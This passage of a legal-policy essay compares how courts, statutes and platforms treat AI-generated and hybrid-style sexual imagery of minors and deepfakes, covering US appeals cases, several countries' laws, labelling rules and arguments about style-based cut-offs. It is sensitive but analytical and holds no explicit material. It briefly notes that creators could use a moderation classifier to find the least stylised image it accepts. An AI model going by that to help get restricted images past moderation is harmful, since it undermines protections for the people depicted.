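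Prosecutors charged Seaton with receiving the cartoons under section 1466A, and with possessing the deleted images under a separate law. The trial judge told the jurors that the possession charge required real minors, while the cartoon charge did not but required them to find the pictures obscene. They convicted Seaton on both charges in May 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to a total of 84 months in prison. Because that sentence covers both crimes, it doesn't show what the punishment would have been for the cartoons alone.

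The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, upheld both convictions on October 24, 2025. Its short opinion, which Hall and Carpenter (2026) reproduce in *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, has almost nothing about style. The judges held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene pictures, whether the children in them are real or fictional. Free Speech Coalition did not help Seaton, because the law in that case had no obscenity requirement. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels as a published one would.

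In March 2026 Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They devoted much of their petition to arguing for a style-based exception, stressing that the pictures were hand-drawn and that nobody could mistake them for photographs. They conceded that the government might have an interest in AI images that people cannot tell from real ones, but saw no such interest in cartoons.

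They also argued that a cartoon character is not a "person" and has no age. An artist can draw an adult who looks young, or a being that isn't human. This makes a drawn character's age hard to judge, and Patreon deals with the problem by requiring that drawn adults look unmistakably adult. But the argument is a weak reading of section 1466A, because Congress listed cartoons by name and added that the minor need not exist.

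Hall and Carpenter's better argument concerns obscenity. They pointed out that almost any juror will find a sexual picture of a child offensive, drawn or not. If so, two of Miller's three requirements do little to protect the defendant, and the outcome depends largely on whether the jury finds serious value in the work, which an artist cannot easily predict. But this vagueness affects obscenity law in general, and the Supreme Court has tolerated it since 1973.

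On March 27 the US Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, waived the right to respond to the petition unless the Court asked for a response. Sauer's *Waiver* (2026) gives no reasons, but the government often takes this step when it expects the Court to deny a petition. It is unclear what the Court then did. A denial would have left the conviction in place without endorsing the Eighth Circuit's reasoning.

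### Anderegg: photorealistic images at home

Six days after the Seaton ruling, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, heard arguments about photorealistic images. The government alleges that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used Stable Diffusion on a laptop to make sexual images of minors and sent some to a child through Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages in October 2023.

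When prosecutors announced Anderegg's arrest in 2024, the Justice Department's second-in-command, Lisa Monaco, said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". In court, however, the department relied on obscenity law, charging him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to someone under 16. It also conceded that the images showed no actual child, which would have given him a defence under the "indistinguishable" definition.

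The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, three Seventh Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, had to decide whether Stanley applied and, if it did, whether the government had a good enough reason to override it.

The government first tried to avoid Stanley by pointing to interstate commerce, since Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee answered that the films in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Earlier courts had limited Stanley in cases about importing, transporting or selling obscene material, but this charge concerned only having it at home.

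The government also argued that Stanley protected only obscene material depicting adults. Lee found no basis for that limit, because the Supreme Court had based its decision on where the films were, not on what they showed.

The remaining question was whether obscene virtual images resemble real abuse images closely enough for Osborne to apply. The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators could no longer tell the two apart. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in Free Speech Coalition, and Lee held that a lower court could not accept them just because technology had changed.

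A higher court could most easily question this step. Free Speech Coalition concerned pictures that were not obscene and might have artistic value. A reason too weak to justify banning those might still justify banning obscene ones, and in Stanley the Court left open the possibility that compelling reasons could override the right to keep certain materials at home. The government pointed out that section 1466A covers only obscene images, but Lee replied that the government's justifications were the same ones the Supreme Court had already dismissed.

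The government might have done better with new evidence. Kennedy had said that it would need to show a much stronger and more direct connection between virtual images and abuse, and Lee found that its lawyers had only repeated their arguments from 2002. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But it had written in 2012 that most research did not suggest that viewing such material causes sex offences in people without other risk factors. Neither finding isolates the effect of AI-generated images.

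### Why the cartoons were punishable and the lifelike images were not

The two outcomes seem backwards if only style is compared. Seaton's lawyers lost with a defense that relied on the pictures being obvious cartoons, while Anderegg won on the possession charge even though the images were lifelike enough to worry the judges.

| | Seaton (Eighth Circuit, 2025) | Anderegg (Seventh Circuit, 2026) |
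|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Obvious cartoons | Photorealistic |
| Real child in the images at issue | No | No, as the government conceded |
| Obscenity | The jury found it | The government alleged it, and the court assumed it |
| Act charged | Receiving | Possessing at home |
| Did the court consider Stanley? | No | Yes, and applied it |
| Result | Conviction upheld | Charge dismissed |

The outcomes differed because prosecutors charged different acts. Seaton's cartoons were also on a computer at home, but he was charged with receiving them, and the right to keep obscene material does not include a right to obtain it from others. Hall and Carpenter did not cite Stanley in their petition. The same reasoning would have upheld Seaton's conviction if his images had been photorealistic and obscene but shown no real child. Stanley would also have protected Anderegg's possession of his images if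 they had been cartoons, and the government would have had an even weaker argument about confusion with real victims.

Obscenity took away the protection in Seaton that Free Speech Coalition gives to other virtual images, but in Anderegg it brought the case under Stanley, which protects private possession even of material that nobody has a right to sell. Osborne, which would have let the government punish possession anywhere, did not apply in Anderegg because the images did not show the abuse of a real child.

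The two rulings therefore do not contradict each other, and Lee does not mention Seaton. The Eighth Circuit's 2019 decision in United States v. Buie is a closer comparison. The court refused to strike down the ban on possession as a whole because the ban covers only obscene pictures. The Seventh Circuit didn't strike it down as a whole either, and held only that the government could not apply it to what Anderegg allegedly kept at home.

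Anderegg's victory is also narrow in practice, because anyone who has a generated picture either made it or got it from someone else, and section 1466A covers both acts. Anderegg is still charged with producing the images, allegedly on the same laptop that stored them. Dissenting in 1971 as the Court narrowed Stanley, Justice Hugo Black joked that Stanley might end up protecting only a man who wrote salacious books in his attic, printed them in his basement and read them in his living room. An image generator lets one person make and view pictures on a single computer at home, and courts may now have to decide whether Stanley protects even that.

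### Calls for the Supreme Court to act

The Seventh Circuit judges had "some misgivings" about following Free Speech Coalition. Lee acknowledged that lifelike virtual images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games that the Supreme Court had discussed in 2002, but under the precedents the court could not count realism against Anderegg.

In a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined and Judge Pryor did not, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee recalled that O'Connor and Thomas had predicted this difficulty, and cited experts who believe it has arrived. Investigators spend time on images of children who do not exist, and abusers may disguise real photographs as computer-generated ones.

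In the concurrence, Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, and Nina Jankowicz cites a similar finding to show that virtual images can have real victims. Lee reasoned that demand for generated images might therefore increase demand for real ones to train on, which would bring the case closer to Osborne. But the record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to decide the point, and finding abuse images in a dataset doesn't by itself show that anyone produced more of them for training.

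The burden AI images place on investigators also depends partly on how many there are. The CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of online child exploitation, received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023. About 4,700 of them were flagged in a category that covered generative AI, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General. That was fewer than one in 7,000, though Lee cites later signs of an influx. Changing the law on possession might not reduce the burden much. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) predicted that platforms would overload the system by reporting all such images, whether or not the First Amendment protected them.

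Most published reactions to the ruling have focused on the Supreme Court. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, the child-protection group PACT urges the justices to revisit their "dial-up-era jurisprudence" and makes the same point about training images. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the ruling shows that the Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual images. In *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World also expected the case to go further.

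The government ordinarily has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear a case. Here that period ended on November 23, 2026, unless the government obtained an extension or first asked the Seventh Circuit to reconsider. No further appeal has been publicly reported, though there may be one. If the Court hears the case, it could overturn Free Speech Coalition, limit Stanley, or adopt something like the line O'Connor drew, which is the only one of these options that would make photorealism part of the constitutional test.

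### What a hybrid image would face

None of the four test images would lead to prosecution under these laws, because they all show clothed adults. But they are useful for testing the style part of the "indistinguishable" definition, which depends on whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual person.

Image A, the invented commuter, would meet that test, and the flat cartoon in Image B would not. The definition also excludes cartoons, but an obvious cartoon like B already fails the viewer test, so the exclusion matters mainly for drawings or paintings so lifelike that viewers take them for photographs.

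Image C, with its cartoon proportions and photographic skin, would probably not meet the definition, because a viewer who notices the enormous eyes is unlikely to think the picture shows a person as they really look. A prosecutor could reply that the viewer might see an altered photograph of a real person, but the definition doesn't make clear whether that would be enough. In Image D, the politician looks entirely real despite the painted street in the background, though a defendant might still call the whole picture a painting. The exclusion has no rule for mixtures. It also names art forms instead of visual features, so it is unclear whether a generated picture in the style of an oil painting counts as a "painting".

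The criminal standard of proof helps the defendant when a picture blends styles. A juror who thinks ordinary viewers would be evenly divided about the picture has a reasonable doubt about whether it is indistinguishable. A content moderator doesn't need that much certainty and could block the same picture.

Two other parts of the federal definition could also apply to a hybrid. One covers pictures whose production involved the sexual abuse of a real minor. If someone ran such a photograph through a cartoon filter, there would still be a real victim, though investigators might find the abuse harder to prove. The other covers pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. The Supreme Court did not rule on this clause in Free Speech Coalition, because the trade association had not challenged it, but remarked that such pictures affect the interests of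 real children. Several appeals courts have since upheld the clause. Pfefferkorn likewise concludes that the First Amendment doesn't protect faked sexual images of real teenage girls. For such a hybrid, whether people can recognise the child matters more than whether the skin looks photographic. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 separately covers intimate images shared without consent, including fakes of adults.

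| Federal provision | What prosecutors must show about the picture | How a hybrid style matters |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real minor in production | Someone abused a real child to make it | Not at all in law, but restyling can hide evidence |
| "Indistinguishable" computer image | An ordinary viewer would think it shows an actual minor | It can decide the case, and the result is hard to predict |
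| Altered image of an identifiable minor | A recognisable child appears to be in sexual conduct | Only if it makes the child unrecognisable or the conduct plainly unreal |
| Section 1466A | It depicts a minor and is obscene | Only indirectly, through apparent age or artistic value |

Under section 1466A, a defendant could not win merely by showing that a picture falls between a photograph and a cartoon, but could argue that the figure's stylised features make its age uncertain or that the work has serious artistic value. The person's conduct would matter more than the picture's style. Someone who received an obscene hybrid in Arkansas could face at least five years in prison. In Wisconsin, the government could not punish someone merely for keeping the same picture at home if it showed no real child.

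## Realism as a test in other countries, deepfake laws and labelling rules

American law treats photorealism mainly as a sign that a picture may show a real victim. Other countries also use realism to decide what is punishable, but they define it differently, so the same hybrid image can be legal in one country and criminal in another. Many newer laws on deepfakes and labelling use realism instead to identify pictures that could deceive people.

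The older criminal laws concern sexual depictions of minors. As before, the four test images serve only to show how each law would classify a picture's style.

### Britain's two offences

England and Wales have two sets of offences for sexual images of children, and a picture's appearance largely decides which one applies. The older set dates from 1978 and covers indecent photographs of children. Since 1994 it has also covered pseudo-photographs, meaning any image "which appears to be a photograph", however it was made and whether or not the child exists.

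*Coroners and Justice Act 2009, Section 62* (2009) created a newer offence of possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. Parliament aimed it at drawings, cartoons, manga and obvious computer graphics, and excluded photographs and pseudo-photographs. Prosecutors have to prove more than indecency. The image must be pornographic, show one of several listed acts or body parts, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with ten for making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph.

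A drawing can therefore be legal when a photorealistic version would not be. But Britain has no equivalent of Stanley v. Georgia, and a person can commit the newer offence just by keeping a cartoon at home. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), a law journal article, argues that the offence is already too broad and that Parliament should narrow it.

*Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, gives prosecutors a simple test for choosing between the offences. If an image would look like a photograph when printed, they should charge it as a photograph or pseudo-photograph. Some AI-generated images are realistic enough to meet this test.

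English judges considered a crude hybrid in Goodland v DPP (2000). Magistrates in Bristol had convicted a man of making a pseudo-photograph by taping two photographs together. The High Court disagreed, according to Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*. Two photographs visibly taped together do not look like one photograph, although the judges thought a photocopy might. By the same reasoning, Images C and D would probably not be pseudo-photographs. The proportions in C and the painted street in D show that neither is a photograph, even though every part of the politician in D looks photographic.

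The law also classifies some hybrids by their origin. The 1978 Act covers tracings and other images derived from a photograph, and the CPS warns prosecutors not to charge these as prohibited images. If someone runs an indecent photograph through a cartoon filter, the result stays in the more serious category even if it looks like a drawing. A hybrid that an AI model generates without a source photograph would be a prohibited image at most, unless it could pass for a photograph.

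### How analysts sort AI images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, uses the same division. In 2025, its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that were criminal under the laws on photographs and pseudo-photographs, and classed another 82 as prohibited images, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* gives cartoons, illustrations and animations as examples of prohibited material.

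Only about 1 percent of the 8,111 items were in the non-photographic category. The IWF counted only illegal material, and a drawing must meet extra conditions to be illegal, so the low share doesn't show that people rarely make stylised material. The IWF also acknowledges that its video figures depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. By contrast, before Denmark changed its law in 2025, most of the computer-generated sexual material that came to the attention of the Danish children's charity Red Barnet was not lifelike enough to be criminal.

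*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The images are also harder to recognise as artificial. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that analysts used to mention an "overly polished" look as a sign of AI, but found in 2025 that this no longer applied. Their realism makes such images easier to class as pseudo-photographs, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a real child needs help.

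### Denmark's old test and its new one

Section 235 of the Danish criminal code bans distributing or possessing sexual photographs, films and "other visual representations" of people under 18. According to the explanatory notes to a 2003 amendment, that phrase covers computer-generated images of invented children only if they look almost exactly like photographs. Drawings and paintings that do not look like photographs are outside the ban.

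The Danish Supreme Court considered this version of the law in the case of a man from Randers who had generated 36,209 images and distributed them online, partly for money. He admitted this and agreed that the pictures looked like photographs, so the courts never had to classify a picture that mixed drawn and photorealistic styles. B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026) reports his lawyer's main argument, that AI-generated figures who look like children are not "persons under 18". The lawyer accepted that the explanatory notes showed an intention to ban such pictures, but argued that people must be able to tell what is criminal from the law itself.

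Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025) contains the judgments of the two lower courts that convicted him. They held that, for a conviction, the images only had to be realistic depictions that looked the same or nearly the same as photographs, whether or not the children existed.

The district court imposed a 15-month sentence but suspended 12 months of it, largely because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the AI models on real abuse images. The appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months and refused, by five votes to one, to suspend any of it. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on October 15, 2026. According to the Supreme Court's summary, quoted in B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026), courts should not take into account whether the people shown are presumably fictitious.

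The case also revealed a weakness in the old test, because a generator's mistake could take a picture outside the law without making its content any less sexual. A police investigator had left obviously fake pictures out of the count, and said he would exclude a figure with three or four arms, for example.

Because the man made the images in 2023, the courts applied the old test, which Denmark replaced on July 1, 2025. Justitsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af straffeloven, retsplejeloven og lov om Offerfonden* (2025), the justice ministry's bill, explains that an image meets the new test if it looks realistic as a whole, even if people can see that a computer made it. The ministry was responding to Red Barnet, which had also found that police were reluctant to pursue lifelike images that were clearly computer-generated.

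According to the notes to the bill, an image counts as realistic if it gives the impression of actually depicting a person under 18, and courts can consider how detailed the skin, hair, eyes and fingers are. A hybrid image can still count if an animation filter has distorted the proportions of the face, or if someone has added a few unreal features such as elf wings or manga eyes. Drawings and cartoon characters without a realistic look remain outside the ban. The test depends on how the picture looks, so a picture made without digital tools can also be covered if it is realistic enough.

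Under this test, Image C's style would probably count as realistic, despite its distorted proportions. The result is less clear under Patreon's criteria or the American definition of "indistinguishable".

However, the detail about hybrids is in the explanatory notes. The amended section still refers only to "other visual representations", as translated in Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Legal Q&A* (2025). The defence lawyer's complaint about the old law therefore also applies to the new test, although the Supreme Court's ruling suggests that Danish judges are unlikely to accept that complaint.

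### Germany, Sweden, Japan and Switzerland

Germany uses realism to decide whether a person may possess a picture, but not whether they may distribute it. Under section 184b of its criminal code, possession is a crime only if the material shows an actual event or one that is *wirklichkeitsnah*, "close to reality". German lawyers generally take this to mean that an average viewer could not rule out that the event really happened. Germany's highest criminal court ruled in 2013 that purely written descriptions do not meet this test. Distributing an obvious cartoon is still a crime, but carries a lower maximum sentence.

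When a picture is hard to classify, the German wording favours the prosecution, because a picture is close to reality if viewers can't tell whether it is real. The American "indistinguishable" definition favours the defendant in such cases. An average viewer could probably still tell from Image C's proportions that it isn't a real scene, unless they suspected that it was a filtered photograph.

Sweden's law on pornographic pictures of children does not distinguish between drawings and photographs. In 2012 its Supreme Court acquitted a manga translator whom two lower courts had convicted of possessing 39 drawings. The court accepted that the drawings fell within the wording of the law, but most of them showed imaginary figures that nobody could mistake for real children, and it held that punishing their possession would restrict freedom of expression more than necessary. It considered one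 drawing realistic enough to be punishable, but found that the translator's professional interest in manga justified his having it. The court created an exception based on style that parliament had not written into the law. A picture that blends styles would be protected only if it clearly showed a fantasy figure, and the court did not say how realistic a picture could be before losing that protection.

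Japan's child pornography law covers only depictions of real children. In January 2020 its Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics based on decades-old photographs of real girls. He argued, among other things, that the girls had grown up by the time he made the pictures. The court held that the pictures had to depict a real child, but that the person depicted did not still have to be under 18 when the pictures were made. The lower courts had compared the graphics with the photographs and asked whether an ordinary person would recognise a faithful depiction of a real child. They convicted him over only three of the 34 images.

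In the Japanese case, it was not enough that the picture was based on a photograph of a real child. It also had to still resemble that child, which is harder to prove the more someone stylises the picture. A photorealistic image of an entirely invented child would be punishable in Denmark but falls outside this Japanese law, although Japan's separate obscenity law may apply.

The law can also treat a picture made from a real person as fictitious. MLex's *Porn that 'de-ages' adults to resemble children is illegal* (2025) summarises a Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgment of November 20, 2025 about pornography in which software had made adults look like children. The court upheld the conviction of a man who had sent such material, and classed the material as "non-actual child pornography". It was illegal because the finished pictures resembled children, even though the people in them were really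 adults.

The table compares how five of the laws treat style in pictures that show a subject the law covers and were made without using a photograph.

| Country | Main test of the picture | Obvious cartoon | Hybrid with the style of Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Would it look like a photograph if printed? | Possession is illegal if it meets the extra conditions, including obscenity | Probably treated like the cartoon |
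| Denmark, since July 2025 | Does it look realistic as a whole? | Outside the ban | Probably inside the ban |
| Germany, possession only | Could an average viewer rule out a real event? | Possession is legal | Probably legal to possess |
| Sweden, possession only | Is it clearly an imaginary figure? | Protected under the 2012 ruling | Uncertain |
| Japan | Does it recognisably depict a real child? | Outside the child pornography law | Outside the child pornography law |

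### Deepfakes and indistinguishable pictures

Laws against deepfakes protect identifiable people, including adults. The United States' TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate pictures of real people without their consent. A fabricated picture counts as a "digital forgery" under the Act only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The PROTECT Act has similar wording, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act's test compares the fabricated picture with a genuine picture of a particular person.

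In a prosecution, jurors decide what a reasonable person would see, but websites often have to make that judgment much sooner. Since May 19, 2026, they have had 48 hours from a valid request by the person shown to remove an intimate picture published without consent. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that websites would delete lawful pictures to avoid penalties. Pictures that blend drawn and photorealistic styles are obvious candidates for such deletion, since a moderator has little time or reason to argue about whether a reasonable person would mistake them for real.

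The Act's definition of a forgery also excludes a visibly painted sexual picture of a named person. Such a picture may humiliate them, but it can be distinguished from a genuine one. The Act doesn't specify whether an obvious "AI-generated" label would make an otherwise convincing picture distinguishable.

Denmark's 2025 bill on sexual deepfakes made it an offence to produce sexual material that improperly manipulates a real person's appearance without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. The Justitsministeriet text does not require the picture to be indistinguishable from a real one, although its examples involve pictures in which the victim appears to have taken part in sexual activity or posed nude. Courts have to judge whether the manipulation was improper, and the notes to the existing law on identity misuse leave room for parody, satire and art. Style can still influence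 that judgement, but a picture would not be exempt just because it looks painted.

### Labelling rules in the European Union, India and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic pictures in a machine-detectable form, whatever their style. People or organisations that use a generator professionally must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

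Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, though generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start putting a hidden mark on their output. A cartoon needs this mark but usually no visible disclosure. The creator of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The person using the generator must first judge whether a picture looks real, and national authorities can later disagree. The Act refers to "a person" who would be misled but does not specify how attentive that person is. This matters for a picture that would deceive someone scrolling past it on a phone but not someone who looks at it for five seconds.

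India's rules on synthetic media took effect on February 20, 2026. They apply to artificially created or altered pictures and recordings that appear real and show people or events in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Generators and platforms must label such content prominently. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools, so the user judges realism before the platform does.

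An earlier draft would have required a visible label covering at least 10 percent of the picture. Technology companies objected, and the government dropped the minimum size. The rules also cut the time allowed for removing unlawful content after an official order, from 36 hours to three. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that this leaves no time for meaningful human review. Hybrid images that software can't classify need such a review most.

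China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, depend much less on realism. Providers must put information identifying AI content in a file's metadata, the data stored with a picture, and must add a visible label to most kinds of generated content that could confuse the public. There is no general exemption for drawings. Platforms sort uploads by the strength of the evidence that AI made them:

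- If the metadata identifies the picture as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If only the user declares it, the label says that the picture may be AI-generated.
- If neither does, but the platform detects signs of generation, the label says that it is suspected to be.

This system can record uncertainty, which a choice between "photorealistic" and "stylised" can't. But the uncertainty is about how someone made the picture, and once the metadata is gone, a platform may be no better at detecting that than at detecting style. Viewers also can't tell from the label whether the scene is misleading. Image B, the flat cartoon of a politician, could carry the same label as a fake photograph of a fire.

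### What platforms ask uploaders to disclose

YouTube, TikTok and Meta let uploaders make the first decision about whether a picture or video needs disclosure under their rules. The usual result is a label, which is milder than a ban. All three platforms focus on realistic material but define it differently.

YouTube requires creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. It exempts clearly unrealistic content, such as animation or someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. The exemption therefore covers impossible scenes as well as drawn ones. A photorealistic video of a mayor riding a dinosaur would probably need no disclosure.

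TikTok requires labels on AI-generated content that contains realistic images, audio or video. Meta requires users to disclose digitally created or altered photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Users do not have to disclose still images, though Meta may label them if its systems detect signs of AI. Read literally, Meta's rule would require a label on the dinosaur video because it looks photorealistic, even though few viewers would believe it.

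Uploaders know how they made a picture, which gives them an advantage over a moderator, but they are less able to judge how it will look to strangers. After working through 20 versions of a hybrid image, an uploader has seen every unreal detail in it. Uploaders who want to deceive people also have no reason to be honest. Platforms can add labels themselves, but then they face the same classification problem.

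Meta has already had a public dispute over a rule that depended on how a video was made. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. Meta had left it up because its policy covered only videos that AI had altered to show people saying things they hadn't said. The board upheld the decision but called the policy "incoherent" and urged Meta to focus on the harm videos could cause. Meta then broadened its labelling.

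### Two tests applied to Images C and D

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Danish rule on sexual images of children both require people to judge a picture "as a whole", but they treat pictures that blend styles very differently. The table compares only their tests of style.

| Image | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture of the person? (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Realistic as a whole, even if visibly computer-made? (Denmark) |
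|---|---|---|
| C: cartoon proportions, photographic skin | No. The enlarged head and eyes show that it isn't authentic. | Probably. The skin is detailed, and the notes allow for distorted proportions. |
| D: photographic politician in a painted street | Uncertain. The street is plainly artificial, but the figure could be a genuine photograph. | Probably. The person looks real, and the painted street doesn't change that. |

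Under the American test, one obvious flaw can be enough to show that a picture is fake, while under the Danish test the rest of the picture can outweigh a few unreal features. Giving a photographic portrait enormous eyes could therefore take it outside the American definition but not necessarily the Danish one.

The laws differ here partly because they have different purposes. The American definition concerns fabricated pictures that viewers could mistake for genuine ones, so it matters whether they would be fooled. The Danish ministry wanted to stop people from sexualising children through lifelike images, and that harm remains even when viewers can tell an image is computer-made.

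## Whether a rule can hold across a continuum

American and Danish lawmakers put the line between realistic and unrealistic pictures in different places, but both assumed that one could be drawn. Blending gives a reason to doubt this, because if a generator can make pictures anywhere between a photograph and a cartoon, perhaps nobody can fairly apply a clause that treats the two differently, wherever the line is drawn.

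### The argument from blending

The case against style-based exceptions can be set out in four steps:

1. Under a style-based exception, a platform permits or refuses a picture depending on whether it counts as stylised or photorealistic.
2. Generators can produce every intermediate degree between the two.
3. No cut-off between them is better justified than a cut-off slightly to either side.
4. Therefore, wherever a platform puts the cut-off, it will treat some nearly identical pictures differently and have no good reason for doing so.

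Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 is close enough to true. Some sliders still jump, but developers are working to remove the jumps. Together, these steps guarantee that some nearly identical pictures will get opposite decisions. Step 3 is the further claim that the platform can't justify the difference.

That complaint is only partly right, because the exact position of a cut-off is arbitrary but its general area isn't. Suppose a platform sets its cut-off at a style strength of 0.55 in the series that turns the commuter from Image A into a cartoon. Nobody could explain why it should be 0.55 and not 0.56. But 0.55 is much easier to defend than 0.05, where the platform would class a portrait as a cartoon even though almost everyone would take it for a photograph. Similarly, 18 is a better voting age than 6, even though nobody becomes fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday.

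The conclusion also isn't enough to justify abolishing these exceptions. An opponent would have to add that treating similar pictures differently does more harm than the exceptions do good. That is hard to accept as a general principle, because it would condemn many other content rules. Violence also comes in degrees, so a platform that bans "graphic" violence has to decide which injuries count, and Patreon has to decide when a drawn figure looks "unmistakably" adult.

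Some of these continua cause much more trouble than others. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, people agreed far more about violence than about realism. How much such disagreement matters for a policy depends on how wide the disputed range is, how many pictures fall into it, and what happens to the people who made them.

### Vague words still have clear cases

The argument from blending resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle named after the word for a heap. A large pile of sand is a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. But if grains are removed one at a time until only one is left, it follows that this single grain must be a heap.

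The same reasoning applies to portraits. In a series of 1,001 versions of the commuter, each very slightly more stylised than the last, the first looks photographic and the final one is a flat cartoon. If any version looks photographic, surely the next one does too, since nobody can see the difference between them. It follows that the cartoon looks photographic, which is absurd.

Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Some think there is a sharp border that nobody can find. Others think that in the middle of the series, the claim that the portrait looks photographic is neither true nor false, or is true only to a degree. Very few conclude that there are no heaps. The same reasoning would also rule out baldness and childhood, so it isn't a special reason to give up on photorealism as a category.

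The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point about law in 1958, using the example of a town that forbids vehicles in its park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car may not be. Hart wrote that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which judges have to decide on some basis other than the meaning of the word. The town can still keep cars out of the park even if people disagree about whether the rule covers roller skates. Images A and B belong to the core of a style-based exception and Image C to its penumbra.

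Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a month of a subject that it allows only in drawn form, and 3 percent of them are hybrids that its moderators classify more or less at random. That makes 30,000 arbitrary decisions. Suppose also that the other 970,000 pictures are split evenly between obvious drawings and obviously photorealistic images. The platform could avoid the arbitrary decisions by refusing everything, but it would then block 485,000 obvious drawings. If it allowed everything instead, it would accept 485,000 obviously photorealistic images. Under either policy, many more than 30,000 pictures would get a decision that the platform's own reasons for the drawing exception don't support.

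### Why speed limits work

Speed limits are the usual example of an arbitrary line that works. Driving at 61 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 59, but few people think a limit of 60 is unjust.

Part of the reason is that there is an agreed way to measure speed. A driver can check the speedometer before breaking the law, and the police can check the same speed with a radar gun. Drivers fined for doing 61 can't complain much that the limit is arbitrary, because they knew where it was and could easily have stayed below it. No instrument measures realism, so the maker of a hybrid picture has no such warning, and two conscientious people can disagree about Image C.

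A platform could define "photorealistic" as any picture that its classifier scores at 0.50 or higher. If the classifier always gave the same picture the same score, nobody could accuse the platform of deciding identical cases differently. But the company could change every score by retraining the classifier, and another company's classifier might score the same picture quite differently. The three nudity filters that Riccio and colleagues tested disagreed on more than half of the censored artworks, which is too often for them to be useful as measuring instruments.

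Creators would also need access to the classifier, as drivers need a speedometer. This would help honest creators comply, but it would also help anyone who wanted a restricted picture to find the least stylised version the platform would accept.

Where the speed limit is 60, many people drive at exactly 60. But someone who slows down from 75 to avoid a fine is driving more safely, which is the purpose of the law. Whether changing a picture to meet a style rule has a similar benefit depends on the reason for the rule. If the platform is worried about deception, and a user makes a fake picture of an explosion look visibly painted to get it accepted, the rule has worked because fewer people will believe the picture. If the platform is worried about people's control over their likeness, a user who restyles a humiliating picture of a classmate may get it accepted without making it any less harmful.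 Users who change pictures just enough to meet the rule are therefore a much bigger problem for a policy meant to protect the people in pictures than for one meant to protect viewers.

That pressure also makes hard cases more common. In the example above, 30,000 pictures, or 3 percent, were hybrids. Suppose the platform refuses some photorealistic pictures, and users try again with more stylised, hybrid versions of 10,000 of them. The number of hybrids rises to 40,000, and the new ones all come from people who wanted something the platform had refused.

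The *Introduction* (2021) to an issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on legal discontinuity reports the legal scholar Lee Fennell's argument that larger categories can sometimes give people less reason to manipulate how others classify them. "Photorealistic" and "stylised" are about as large as categories can be, but users still have a strong incentive to move a picture from one to the other, because permission depends on the category and restyling takes almost no effort.

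### When a detailed rule pays for itself

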